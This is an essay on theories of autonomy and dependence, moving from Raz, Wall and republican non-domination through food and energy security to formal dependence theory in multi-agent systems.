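Some philosophers hold that autonomy consists only in having certain mental capacities and a certain psychological structure. On this view, the man in the pit may have lost his freedom but not his autonomy, like a prisoner who refuses to recant. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, uses the pit to argue against them. Even if the man fell in through bad luck, and nobody pushed or tricked him, he can't lead his life on his own terms. So it seems that circumstances can take away autonomy without any interference from other people.

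Wall sees a weakness in the example. It is hard to imagine anyone being satisfied in a pit, so we might attribute the man's lack of autonomy to his state of mind. Wall therefore imagines someone whose life is just as they want it. If they would choose something else, they would get that instead, but they have no control over whether this happens. This person is about as secure as anyone could be. (A small child with devoted parents comes close.) Wall thinks this life still lacks something because the person can't shape it.

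Defenders of the psychological view can still reject that judgment, but the disagreement about the pit doesn't depend on the food supply. They judge the man by how his mind works and Raz judges him by his options, so neither side would have reason to change its verdict if a harmless neighbour lowered his meals on a rope. Both sides could agree about the commander of the well-stocked fortress if he were under a hypnotist's control. He would lack nothing and be in no danger, but hardly anyone would say that he governed himself.

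Autonomy can also exist without either property. The patient with one source of her drug might run a business, raise children and argue with her doctors, and on most accounts she governs her own life. People sometimes exercise their autonomy by giving up self-sufficiency. Wall points out that we lead our lives on our own terms partly by making binding commitments, such as marriages, that close off later options. A farmer's daughter who sells the land and trains as a violinist may never be able to grow her own food again, but she still governs herself. Wall adds that such commitments have limits, because he thinks an autonomous life requires a person to keep making her own decisions, not just one free choice at the start.

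Insecurity can still seriously damage autonomy. According to Holtzapffel, Raz denies that someone so poor that she has to live day by day can live autonomously, because she can consider only short-term solutions. But risk alone doesn't have this effect. If two patients face the same chance of a shortage and only one spends every afternoon telephoning pharmacies, she has fewer real options than the other, though her case is less extreme than the hunted woman's.

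### Measuring what one can do alone

In *Towards a measure of Autonomy and what it means for EA*, a July 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, WillPearson (2017) tried to quantify the everyday idea of autonomy, which he defined as the ability to do a thing by oneself. He labelled the post exploratory, but he set out his steps unusually clearly, so it is easy to see where security enters his reasoning and where it drops out.

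1. Take one activity and find its *capability footprint*, the volume of physical space that the activity requires.
2. Check whether this footprint contains other agents, or equipment that other agents maintain. If it does, the person isn't autonomous in that activity.
3. List the person's *vital set*, the activities that sustain her and give her life meaning.
4. Take the vital activities in which she isn't autonomous and combine their footprints into one region, the non-autonomous vital footprint. Smaller is better.
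5. Divide the number of activities in the vital set by the footprint. The result is the *vital capability density*.

If *V* is the vital set and *F* is the combined region, then

density = (number of activities in *V*) / (volume of *F*).

The last step is needed because a small footprint alone is easy to get. Anyone who went back to Stone Age technology would have one but could do very little. Dividing by the footprint gives a higher score to people who can do many things within a small space.

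Opening a door usually passes the test in step 2, since nobody else has to help. Switching on a light doesn't, unless the house is off the grid, because other people maintain the wiring, the grid and the power stations, even though a person can flip the switch alone. Someone who navigates by GPS depends on the satellites' operators, who could switch them off or degrade the signal. The footprint of a map and compass includes the Earth's molten core, which produces the magnetic field, but the navigator is autonomous because no agent maintains the core. Autonomy at this stage therefore depends on whether other agents are in the footprint, not on its size.

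Elsewhere in the post, WillPearson says that owning solar panels makes a person energy-independent only for as long as the panels last, and that real independence requires being able to make and recycle them. By that standard, the navigator in the compass example would have to be able to make a compass to be really independent.

WillPearson counts breathing as autonomous even though it depends on oxygen from plants, which he considers agents, because the world's plants are very unlikely to cut off the supply all at once. He argues more generally that if there are enough agents and they have an incentive to carry on, we can treat them like the environment, since "You only lose autonomy when agents can decide to stop you performing an action." He says the same would be true of an ideal free market, because if one company stopped selling a product, another would supply it.

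This exemption would change the trading city from "dependent" to "autonomous". The reason is roughly that three suppliers are safer than one farm. But he immediately withdraws the exemption because, he says, natural monopolies, government regulation, intellectual property and changing economic times might make products unavailable in the real world. So he assumes that no humans can be involved in an autonomous activity.

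His reasons don't support such a strict rule. A monopoly has only one supplier, and regulation or an economic slump can stop many suppliers at once, like the storm on the mountain road. These are good reasons to check how concentrated a market is and what its suppliers have in common, but excluding every human supplier treats a 5% chance of a storm as a certainty. It is also odd to exempt the plants but not thousands of bakers, who have at least as clear an incentive to carry on.

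Without the exemption, the measure tracks self-sufficiency but mostly leaves out security. Suppose a household with one supplier adds two more as backups. If all three count towards the footprint, the footprint grows and the household's score falls, even though its chance of going hungry drops from 20% to 0.8% (leaving out the storm). If only the supplier it currently uses counts, the backups don't change the score. Yet WillPearson wants a small footprint partly because a large one makes a person's essential activities easier to disrupt.

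Raz's two cases are also a problem for this measure. Nobody else is involved in anything the hunted woman does, so her non-autonomous footprint is zero. Calculating the density then means dividing by zero, and if we avoid that by giving her a tiny footprint, she scores higher than almost anyone alive. The man in the pit gets the same result. The measure could instead use the footprint of all vital activities, which is never zero, but a man who lives in a few cubic metres would still score very high with only a handful of activities.

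The numerator has problems too. Cooking could count as one activity or five, depending on whether frying and boiling are counted separately. Wall also gives a reason to doubt that having more options always increases autonomy. Some options tempt people away from what they wanted to do with their lives, as the Sirens' song would have tempted Ulysses, so adding one can make people less able to live on their own terms.

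One commenter on the post objected to two of the reasons given for wanting autonomy, that a person may disagree morally with the larger system and that the system may be hostile to her. The commenter wrote that it is just as plausible that the system enforces the right standards and a minority wants to keep slaves or pollute the seas. WillPearson replied that slavery and pollution would interfere with other people's vital activities, and that he was arguing for making more actions physically possible, not for permitting all of them. The reply helps with the examples, but in it WillPearson concedes that a high score for one person can be bad for others.

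The same commenter also saw no reason to value autonomy for its own sake. All the arguments in the post supported it as a means to something else, such as surviving a catastrophe or getting by without a job. The commenter argued that we should therefore work on catastrophes and the welfare of people who lose their jobs, and use autonomy where it helps. This seems to me the stronger objection, though it applies only to autonomy in the sense of doing things alone. If security is the goal, the household with three suppliers has no reason to want a higher density.

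Another commenter quoted the philosopher John Danaher's summary of Raz's three conditions, which are rationality, having options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. Danaher treats each as a matter of degree, so people can be equally autonomous with different mixtures of the three. The conditions don't include how much a person can do without help. WillPearson agreed that the summary looked like a good place to start.

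### Homegrown food and secure food

WillPearson also mentions a possible drawback of self-sufficiency. The psychologist Steven Pinker has suggested that economic interdependence helped produce the long peace between the great powers, because countries don't want to disrupt the people they trade with. If so, a state that stopped needing its neighbours might be in more danger from them.

Governments have argued about this mostly in connection with food. The political economist Jennifer Clapp, in *Food self-sufficiency* (2017), discusses the usual measure, the self-sufficiency ratio:

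production / (production + imports − exports) × 100.

A country that grows 8 million tonnes of grain, imports 3 million and exports 1 million has a self-sufficiency ratio of 8/(8 + 3 − 1), or 80%. Under the definition governments adopted at the 1996 World Food Summit, food security exists when all people at all times have physical and economic access to enough safe and nutritious food. This definition doesn't mention where the food comes from, and it is about people, whereas the ratio is about a country. India exports more rice than any other country, but in the early 2020s UN agencies estimated that more than a tenth of its people were undernourished. Singapore imports over 90% of its food, and in 2019 it came first in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Global Food Security Index.

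A high self-sufficiency ratio can even hide the risk of a shortage. Before 2022 the United States made about 98% of the infant formula it consumed. In February of that year the manufacturer Abbott shut one plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after reports of bacterial infections in babies. By early May, the retail tracker Datasembly put the national out-of-stock rate at 43%. Tariffs and safety rules had kept most foreign formula off the market, so the policies that made the country nearly self-sufficient had also left it with few other suppliers. The government then flew in formula from Europe.

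Growing food at home can still be worthwhile. Clapp rejects a simple choice between closed borders and completely free trade, and argues that countries can sensibly aim for different points in between. The food crisis of 2007–08 shows why some of them want more domestic production. Several rice exporters restricted sales to protect their own consumers, and the world price roughly tripled within months. Each restriction raised the price and gave the next exporter a reason to follow, so the suppliers' failures were far from independent. A poor country that imports most of its rice has good reason to fear another such crisis.

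### Before and after a country adapts

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the international relations scholars Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished a country's *sensitivity* from its *vulnerability*. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly an outside change hurts the country before it alters its policies. Vulnerability is how much the country still suffers after it has altered them. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a sudden rise in price. But if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other can't, the second is more vulnerable, and so less secure. A measure of self-sufficiency based on import share would be the same for both.

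Russia's gas exports to Europe are a good recent test. According to the European Commission, Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports in 2021. During 2022 it cut most of its pipeline deliveries. The EU was extremely sensitive by this standard, since the benchmark European gas price rose from around €20 per megawatt-hour in early 2021 to more than €300 in August 2022.

The EU turned out to be less vulnerable to losing Russian gas than many people had feared. Governments filled their gas stores, bought liquefied gas by ship and asked people to use less. Germany, which had relied on Russia for more than half of its gas and had no terminal for liquefied gas, opened its first in December 2022. EU gas demand between August 2022 and March 2024 was about 18% below the average of the preceding years, and by 2024 Russia's share of imports had fallen to about 19%. But households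 paid much higher bills, and some fertiliser plants and other heavy users of gas cut production. Those costs count as vulnerability because they remained after the policies had changed.

The EU got through this without becoming self-sufficient. It still imports the great majority of its gas, mostly from other suppliers. In the table, it moved some way from the patient's position towards the trading city's, without moving up a row. How far it moved is debatable, because by 2024 a single country, the United States, was supplying nearly half of the EU's liquefied gas.

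A probability of failure also doesn't distinguish an accident from a supplier's decision. In April 2022 the Russian company Gazprom cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria after they refused to pay in roubles. A storm could be just as likely to stop the supply, but only the company can offer to restart it on conditions.

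## Is autonomy lost through dependence or through another's power?

Suppose storms no longer block the mountain road, but its owner closes it in 5% of years, exactly as often as the storm did. The household that buys its food from three suppliers along this road still goes hungry in about 5.8% of years. Its supply is as reliable as before, but most people would probably rather have a storm close the road than have an owner close it.

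Like Gazprom, the owner can attach conditions to the use of the road. Suppose the village elects a mayor every spring, and the owner closes the road whenever the household votes against his brother. In nineteen years out of twenty, the household gives in.

| | Storm | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of closure if the household votes for the brother | 5% | 0% |
| Chance of closure if it votes against him | 5% | 100% |
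| Share of years with a closure | 5% | 5% |

A measure of security depends only on the last row. If the household gave in every year, the road would never close. The household would then have a safer food supply than it had under the storm, but the owner would decide its vote every time. So people can be completely controlled even when their supply never fails.

Rousseau relied on this difference when he claimed that dependence on things does no harm to freedom, and several modern theories develop it. Most of them are theories of freedom rather than autonomy, but they describe freedom from other agents' power, which is autonomy from B where B is another agent.

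### How need becomes power

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined power and dependence together, as properties of a relation. He thought it was a mistake to treat power as an attribute of a person. He argued that "X has power" is empty until we specify over whom, since someone can dominate one neighbour and give way to another. A's dependence on B, written D(A, B), rises with how much A wants the things that B controls and falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, taking into account what A would have to give up to do so. A job offer from another town doesn't make an employee much less dependent on her boss if the train fare would use up half the wage.

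A's power over B, written P(A, B), is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome. Emerson's main claim is that each party's power equals the other's dependence:

P(A, B) = D(B, A) and P(B, A) = D(A, B).

The road's owner has this power even if he never asks for anything. Other kinds of dependence can create the same power. In Emerson's example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may go along with a crime he would normally refuse to commit, just as someone who depends on a road may give its owner his vote.

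Because the household and the owner each have power over the other, the household has four ways to reduce his advantage. It can learn to want less of what comes up the road, help to build another road, give the owner an honoured place in village life that he would hate to lose, or join with every other household to withhold his tolls. The last two make him more dependent on the household without making it any less dependent on him, which gives it something to bargain with. But Emerson points out that balance doesn't remove power, since two people who need each other badly can each have great influence over the other.

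He distinguishes these changes from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that obeying hurts less. In his example, an unpopular girl with a strict upbringing badly wants to date, and a young man who occasionally takes her out presses her for sex. His power shrinks if she loses interest in dating. If she revises her moral views instead, this conflict disappears, but she is just as vulnerable to his next demand. A questionnaire about whether she endorses what she does might show an improvement in both cases.

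The equation leaves out whatever stops the stronger party from exploiting the dependence. A patient on a ventilator depends on the night nurse for her life, but a nurse who asked her for money would lose his job and probably go to prison. Emerson discusses norms, and treats authority as power that a group has made legitimate. But he defines dependence only by wants and alternatives, so it is better to read the equation as describing the power someone would have if nothing stopped him from exploiting the dependence.

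### The kind master

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) make this missing element central. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces their idea to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a master however much latitude the master allowed. Pettit defines a person as dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

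The standard example is a slave with a kind master. He never interferes with how she spends her days, but he could start at any time, so she does everything with his permission. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, agree that she is better off than a cruel master's slave, but maintain that she is dominated in the same sense. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could fire people for their political opinions but lets them say what they like at election time.

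A person can also interfere with someone without dominating them. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) illustrates Pettit's view with a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only with twenty-four hours' notice. When she makes him wait, she interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions. If she kept the key out of spite, or even out of concern for his health, she would dominate him.

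Pettit prefers the old word "independency" to "independence", because the latter suggests self-sufficiency. His free person may need many things from other people, but she must be protected enough to look them in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. Passing this "eyeball test" depends on what reasons she has rather than on how she feels, since a timid man may fear someone who has no power to interfere with him, and a brave slave may fear nobody.

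Frank Lovett gave the idea a more exact form in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). For him, domination has three conditions:

1. One party depends on a social relationship, to a degree that we measure by the cost of leaving it.
2. The other party has more power in the relationship.
3. No effective rules, procedures or shared goals constrain how the stronger party uses that power.

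The kind master meets all three of Lovett's conditions. The president of a chess club may be a petty tyrant, but members can easily leave, so the first condition, dependence, hardly holds. The nurse does not meet the third. Lovett's idea of dependence also includes more than needing something that another agent supplies. A bank clerk with a gun to his head is dependent in this sense because he could be killed for trying to leave.

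Defenders of the liberal view, on which freedom is the absence of interference, reply that probability is enough to distinguish the owner from the storm. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, explain that liberals weigh each possible interference by how likely it would be if the person tried to act, and also ask which actions she can perform together. The household facing the storm can vote against the brother and still have an open road in 95% of years, whereas under the owner it can vote against the brother or have an open road, but never both.

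Someone with no master and someone whose master will certainly never use his power face the same probability of interference from a master. Carter and Shnayderman regard the second case as wildly unrealistic, because a kind master may change, sell the slave, or die without arranging her release. They are probably right about slavery, but plenty of people work for decades under a boss who could ruin them and never does. Liberals consider such employees almost entirely free from him, while republicans think his good nature is the wrong sort of protection.

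### Which obstacles count, and where

Christian List and Laura Valentini separate two questions in this debate, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016). The first is whether all relevant constraints make a person unfree or only arbitrary ones do. The second is whether freedom requires constraints to be absent only from the actual world or also from other possible worlds, meaning other ways things could have gone. Combining the answers gives four conceptions of freedom.

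| | Absent from the actual world | Absent from nearby possible worlds too |
|---|---|---|
| **All relevant constraints** | Non-interference | Independence |
| **Only arbitrary constraints** | Moralised non-interference | Non-domination |

List and Valentini defend independence. If *N* is the set containing the actual world and the possible worlds near it, then

A is free to do X ⇔ in every world in *N*, there is no relevant constraint on A's doing X.

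Moen (2024) explains in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that List and Valentini measure how near a possible world is by how likely someone would be to succeed in interfering if he tried, however unlikely he is to try. A world in which the kind master forbids his slave to take a nap is therefore near the actual one.

They give two tests for a definition of freedom. It should count a constraint as making someone unfree if the constraint would need to be justified, and it should fit reasonably well with how people talk. Both tests support considering what could happen as well as what does, because slavery requires justification even under a kind master, and people ordinarily call slaves unfree. Both also support including all constraints, whether or not they are justified. A burglar who has had a fair trial is unfree in his cell, and whoever locked him up owes him a justification, even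 if there is a good one.

Pettit wouldn't call the burglar unfree in his sense, provided that the law is under suitable popular control. List and Valentini think he can say this only by making a moral judgement about which of the burglar's interests count. Pettit denies this, because by "arbitrary" power he means unchecked power, and whether power is checked is a matter of fact. But almost any democratic law goes against what somebody wants. To explain how citizens who voted against a law or hate it still control it, Pettit needs more than the fact that somebody checks the government.

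### Autonomy as the absence of rule by others

These philosophers mostly leave aside what happens in a person's mind. Garnett's *The Autonomous Life* extends their approach to autonomy itself, treating self-rule as the absence of rule by others. Most theories instead treat it as rule by the self, and then have to explain which part of a person is the self. For Garnett, a person is autonomous to the extent that other people would find it hard to subject her to their wills. A gullible man is therefore not autonomous, even if he is lucky enough never to meet a swindler.

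One person can get another to do things by changing her options or her preferences. If he changes her options, she is subject to his will when she can't reasonably refuse and wouldn't endorse the pressure, even if he doesn't intend it. Garnett describes a husband who flies into violent rages whenever his wishes go unmet, though he hardly thinks about his wife. If he changes her preferences, she is subject to his will when he means to influence her in a way that she wouldn't endorse if she knew about it. If she hires a hypnotist to help her quit smoking, she isn't subject to his will unless he also secretly gives her a desire to buy his book.

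This lets Garnett answer the problem of manipulation that troubled Frankfurt, because a person's endorsement doesn't count if it results from her earlier subjection to someone's will. The chain of earlier influences has to end, because nobody can have performed infinitely many acts of manipulation. Garnett therefore doesn't have to decide which of her desires express her true self. But he does need facts about what she would endorse, and someone deeply divided about her life may not have a settled answer.

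The account also explains why philosophers' lists of conditions for autonomy look miscellaneous. Legal rights protect a wife from her husband's orders. Confidence in her own judgement protects her if he tries to convince her that she is going mad, as the husband does in the 1944 film *Gaslight*. Critical reflection makes it harder for her parents and teachers to control what she does as an adult. Garnett compares a school that teaches pupils to question what they learn with one that forbids it. Both schools instil beliefs, but the first is much less able to predict what its former pupils will do with them.

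Garnett puts self-sufficiency on the same list. The recluse who grows his own food is harder to push around, which explains why people admire him as a model of autonomy. But he gives up love, friendship and community, and he overlooks the ways that good laws and loyal friends could have protected him. An agent doesn't need any particular trait on the list, only enough of them to reach some threshold.

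This threshold allows for ordinary social life, but arrogance also helps people reach it. A man who never takes advice is hard to manipulate, and Garnett accepts that such arrogance adds to the man's autonomy, while calling it an unattractive way to gain autonomy. This view is consistent, though many people would hesitate to say that someone governs himself well because he refuses advice.

Garnett means his account to describe whole lives rather than single choices. A person can therefore autonomously choose a subordinate life in which she will have little autonomy, and we may have to respect her choice. The account isn't designed to help a doctor judge whether a patient's decision about surgery is autonomous.

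### Could a coalition always overpower you?

The view that unused power can take away freedom seems to make too many people unfree. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though no one master could do so alone. In one version, one master is ready to interfere and the others are too kind to help. In another, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is unfree in both, because in both he would be wise to stay on good terms with his masters. But everyone lives among people who could overpower her if they joined forces, so if she is unfree whenever only their consciences stop them, nobody is free.

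Lovett and Pettit reply that a group that could acquire an ability doesn't yet have it. Suppose that any two of a jogger's neighbours could successfully attack her in the park. Even if two of them wanted to, each would have to know that the other did, and they would need an obvious way to act, such as a time and a place. Looking for a partner in an assault is also risky. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the segregated American South knew that if one of them told a Black man to leave, the rest would back him up, so they could dominate the man without saying a word.

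This reply works well for strangers in a park, but less well for small communities. Simpson describes a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, who draws water from a village well. The villagers used to lynch people for this, but now they all sincerely reject caste. If they changed their minds, they would probably learn each other's views within days, and they already know where the well is. So Lovett and Pettit may have to say that he still isn't free, even though nobody wishes him harm.

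They accept that a group may be so close to acquiring the ability to interfere that its potential victim has reason to be afraid. In their view he doesn't yet suffer domination, because his fear comes from the probability that the group will acquire that ability. This concession weakens their position, because the slave with three kind masters may have to flatter them just as the slave with one does, and the need to flatter was a large part of the argument for calling the slave with one kind master unfree.

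List and Valentini's definition has more trouble with the objection, because it doesn't require a coalition. Carter and Shnayderman imagine a man called Mark, who falls asleep next to his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife. She never would, but the possible world in which she does counts as near, because she would succeed if she tried. So on this definition Mark is as unfree as the slave, and so is anyone who crosses a road in front of a driver. Treating freedom as a matter of degree doesn't help, because Mark's wife could interfere at least as easily as the master could.

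Giving Mark better protection doesn't save the definition either. Moen points out that protecting people from one another means restricting what they can do. A locked door keeps a burglar out by constraining the burglar, and on List and Valentini's definition every such constraint makes someone unfree. So a definition that counts all constraints as unfreedom can't also require that everybody be protected against them. Republicans avoid this problem because they don't have to count a suitably controlled lock or police patrol as making anyone unfree.

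The objection therefore succeeds against any view that freedom requires interference to be impossible, but it doesn't refute the more modest view that people are free when others can't interfere easily or with impunity. Lovett and Pettit hold something like the modest view, since they grant that total protection is impossible. Moen complains that they are vague about how much protection freedom requires. That seems fair, although Garnett's threshold is also vague, as are most useful standards of safety.

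### Who controls the protector?

The village needs a government stronger than the road's owner to stop him from using the road to buy votes. But such a government could also close the road. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit answers that a state's coercion doesn't dominate its citizens if they share control over it equally. They exercise this control by voting, going to court and protesting, and as a last resort by revolting.

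Simpson turns this answer into a dilemma. If the people are too weak to resist the state, it dominates each of them. If they are strong enough to resist it, they can also crush any individual, so the people dominate her instead.

Lovett and Pettit answer with the same distinction. In a healthy democracy, citizens know that many others would join them if the government cancelled an election, but they have no similar understanding about attacking a randomly chosen neighbour. This answer is much weaker for a member of a despised minority, against whom the majority may have the same understanding that the café's customers had. Lovett and Pettit regard this as a failure of government that better institutions can correct, but the same majority may have to vote for those institutions.

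An equal share of control can also be very small. One voter among fifty million decides almost nothing, unlike the drinker, who decides when his friend returns the key. Moen reports Ian Carter's objection that the two kinds of control aren't comparable, since hardly anyone wants to go to prison, even under a law that the people control.

Simpson concludes that freedom also requires civic virtue. Pettit can't accept virtue as the final safeguard, because relying on other people's virtue looks like relying on a master's kindness. But a master's kindness is one person's disposition, and if it fails, nothing else protects the slave. When a whole society supports a norm, someone who breaks it faces opposition from everyone else. This is safer for the same reason that three suppliers are safer than one, and it has the same weakness. As Simpson pointed out in a later reply, norms can collapse everywhere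 at once, so the protection is never complete.

### Obstacles that nobody controls

All these accounts describe relations between agents, so they barely cover obstacles that nobody creates. Simpson notes that Pettit is mainly concerned with specific obstacles, such as a roadblock that keeps a driver out of the city centre, rather than general ones, such as a fuel shortage that keeps him from driving anywhere. Garnett would say that Raz's hunted woman and the man in the pit may be autonomous but lack freedom, because they have so few options. He considers this disagreement with Raz largely terminological, since he counts options under freedom rather than autonomy. Leaving out such obstacles matters little for a theory of domination, but it matters a good deal for an account of whether someone can lead her own life, since an animal can prevent the hunted woman from doing anything but run from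 it.

Nature also affects how much power people have over one another. If hail destroys a village's crops, everyone becomes more dependent on the one neighbour whose granary is full, so by Emerson's equation he gains power although he has done nothing. The hail doesn't dominate the villagers, but they may soon be working his fields on his terms. Someone who cares only about domination therefore still has a reason to care about harvests, and material resources such as a reserve of grain are some of the best protection against other people's power.

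Compulsion is harder for Garnett's account to explain. An addict who buys from a dealer depends on him in Emerson's sense, and Garnett can explain what is wrong, since the dealer can make her do almost anything. But if she grows her own poppies, lives alone and is too stubborn for anyone to exploit, nobody has power over her. On Garnett's account, the craving may then take away some of her freedom while leaving her autonomous. Kant would have called her heteronomous, like the hermit who does whatever he feels like. Many philosophers who reject the rest of Kant's view would still agree that she lacks autonomy, and they can't explain this by another person's power.

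## How have researchers defined an agent's autonomy by what it depends on?

A program that works alongside others has to work out what it can do alone and which others to ask for the rest. Cristiano Castelfranchi, Rosaria Conte, Jaime Sichman and their colleagues developed dependence theory in the 1990s partly to let programs do this. The theory belongs to the study of multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people act in a shared environment. Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993), in *Foundations for interaction*, argued that explaining how autonomous agents interact requires a theory of how they depend on one another.

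Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of dependence. Grossi and Turrini, in *Dependence Theory via Game Theory*, quote an early one that says, roughly, that A depends on B when A has a goal it can't achieve itself and B is able to do something that would achieve it. This gives B power over A, as in Emerson's sociology. Sichman's definition is the easiest to calculate with because it specifies what "able" means.

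### Goals, plans, actions and resources

Sichman and Demazeau (2001), in *On Social Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent by its goals, the actions it can perform, the resources it controls and the plans it knows. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and an action may require resources. They treat actions and resources separately because lending something is usually less trouble for the helper than doing something. For example, someone who needs an English word in Portuguese can borrow a colleague's dictionary instead of interrupting her work to ask for a translation.

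Let *S* be a set of plans for the goal *g*. Write Act(A) for the actions that A can perform and Res(A) for the resources it controls, and write act(*p*) and res(*p*) for the actions and resources that a plan *p* requires. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the list on the left is also in the list on the right. If A has the goal *g*, then given *S*:

- A is action-autonomous for *g* ⇔ some plan *p* in *S* has act(*p*) ⊆ Act(A).
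- A is resource-autonomous for *g* ⇔ some plan *p* in *S* has res(*p*) ⊆ Res(A).
- A is socially autonomous for *g* ⇔ A is both action-autonomous and resource-autonomous for *g*.

If *S* contains at least one plan, but none in which A can perform every action, A is action-dependent for *g*. A is action-dependent *on B* if, in addition, some plan in *S* requires an action that B can perform and A can't. Resource dependence is defined the same way, and A is socially dependent if it is action-dependent or resource-dependent. An agent with a goal but no plan for it is neither autonomous nor dependent.

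Sichman and Demazeau say in a footnote that they use "autonomy" as a synonym for "auto-sufficiency", so their definitions define self-sufficiency separately for each goal.

### Getting a meal

Suppose agent A wants a meal and knows two ways to get one. It can cook rice, which requires fuel, or eat bread and cheese cold. A can perform every action in both plans and owns all the food, but only one seller, B, has fuel.

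When A has both plans, it is action-autonomous because it can perform the actions in either one, and resource-autonomous because it owns everything the cold meal requires. One self-sufficient plan is enough, so A doesn't depend on B for a meal, although it can't cook without her.

Without the cold meal, *S* contains only the cooking plan. A is still action-autonomous but is now resource-dependent, and it depends on B. The same is true if the bread and cheese are in the cupboard but A never thinks of eating them cold. A neighbour who did think of it would judge A autonomous, because the definitions allow her to use her own set of plans to reason about A.

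If three sellers stock the fuel, A is just as dependent as before, and it now depends on each of the three. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), a paper from Castelfranchi's institute in Rome, calls this OR-dependence, because help from any one of several agents is enough. In AND-dependence, A needs help from all of them. A would need all three sellers if it also lacked a stove and a pot, and each seller stocked only one of the three items.

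| What A can use | Status for the meal | Sellers A depends on | Can A still eat if a seller leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold food, or fuel from one seller | Autonomous | None | Yes |
| Fuel from one seller | Dependent | One | No |
| Fuel from any of three sellers | Dependent | Three | Yes |
| Fuel, stove and pot from three different sellers | Dependent | Three | No |

The last two rows differ greatly in how often A goes hungry. If each seller is closed one day in five, independently of the others, and any seller will do, A goes hungry on 0.8% of days, like the household with three food suppliers. If A needs all three sellers, it eats on only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of days and goes hungry on the other 48.8%. A program that only listed its dependence relations would find three in both cases.

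The theory has a way to tell them apart. Sichman and Demazeau call a plan feasible if each thing it requires is available from at least one agent now present. They designed their agents for open systems, where agents come and go, so an agent checks which plans are feasible before it commits to a goal. It could run the same check with one seller removed, which gives the last column of the table.

d'Inverno and Luck (1996), in *A Formal View of Social Dependence Networks*, proposed a stricter definition of dependence. They objected that if only some of A's plans involve B, we should speak of B's possible help rather than A's dependence, and they suggested that A really depends on B only if every plan requires something that B can do and A can't. If A could cook either with B's fuel or with C's electricity, it would depend on both by Sichman and Demazeau's definition and on neither by this one.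 But if we extend the stricter definition to resources, A still depends on all three fuel sellers. Its only plan requires fuel, each of them has some, and the definition doesn't consider whether anyone else could supply it too.

The definition of social autonomy is also flawed, because it doesn't require the same plan to pass both tests. Suppose A can cook but has no fuel, and owns a rod and bait but can't fish. The cooking plan makes it action-autonomous and the fishing plan makes it resource-autonomous. A therefore counts as socially autonomous for a meal, even though it can't carry out either plan on its own. Requiring a single plan with both act(*p*) ⊆ Act(A) and res(*p*) ⊆ Res(A) would fix this.

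It is also unclear what it means to control a resource. d'Inverno and Luck mention a printer that several people share but that the manager may always use first. They conclude that a resource in this theory is in effect a benevolent agent, one that always does what its owner requires. A rich man could then list an obedient cook among his resources and count as needing nobody. Rousseau would have disagreed, because he thought that masters depend on their servants.

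Even with these repairs, the core definitions would treat A the same whether its bread is in a locked larder or on the doorstep. A is autonomous until someone steals the bread, and then becomes dependent. Sichman and Demazeau also infer that an autonomous agent can always achieve its goal because it can perform every action itself, but this is true only if its actions never fail. These definitions determine an agent's row in the earlier table of the fortress, the farmer, the trading city and the patient, but not its column.

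Sichman (1998) says in *DEPINT* that other agents with complementary skills enhance an agent's autonomy and power. He is right about power, since A can get hot food only because somebody sells fuel. But by his own definition, adding sellers cannot make A autonomous.

### When the other side needs something too

B may refuse to sell. Sichman's agents are explicitly free not to help one another, so an agent that needs help has to work out who is likely to agree. For this he classifies dependence by its direction. If A depends on B, the dependence is

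- unilateral if B doesn't depend on A for any goal;
- mutual if B depends on A for the same goal;
- reciprocal if B depends on A for a different goal.

His example is a research laboratory. An expert in telecommunications has to review a paper on signal processing, and an expert in signal processing has to review one on telecommunications. Each can do the other's job, so their dependence is reciprocal and they can swap papers. Both also have to review a paper on software engineering. They are dependent for that goal too, but nobody in the laboratory is able to assess the paper.

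Another member wants to write a paper on multi-agent systems but can't typeset it in LaTeX. Three colleagues can. Two are reviewers who need nothing from him, and the third is a young researcher who wants to write the same paper but has no plan for it. By the definitions, the author and the young researcher are mutually dependent, at least given the author's plan. Sichman advises agents to prefer such a partner, because someone who wants the same result won't accept help without returning it. They should also prefer a partner who already knows about the dependence, because she won't need to be convinced of it.

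These definitions cover only actions. Sichman and Demazeau set resource dependence aside at this stage, and in the rest of their paper "autonomous" means action-autonomous. In this sense, A is autonomous even when it has no cold food and only one fuel seller, because it can do all the cooking.

*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* includes resources again and adds a measure of how well placed A is to bargain. If we leave out differences in ability, each agent who can help A and also needs A's help adds

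1 / (1 + *n*)

to A's negotiation potential, where *n* is the number of others who are competing for that agent's help and have something to offer in return. Suppose A is a mason, and three fuel sellers each have a wall that needs mending. If nobody else approaches them, A's potential is 3. If each seller has two other customers with useful skills, it falls to 3 × 1/3 = 1, the same as with one seller and no competitors. Sellers who need nothing from A add nothing, however many there are.

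Agents can make an exchange even if no two of them need each other. For example, a fuel seller may need a dentist, the dentist a mason, and the mason fuel. Only one agent in each pair needs the other, but all three can get what they want. Grossi and Turrini use game theory to explain why such cycles make cooperation possible. They say that A depends on B in a particular outcome if what B does in that outcome is best for A, given what everyone else does.

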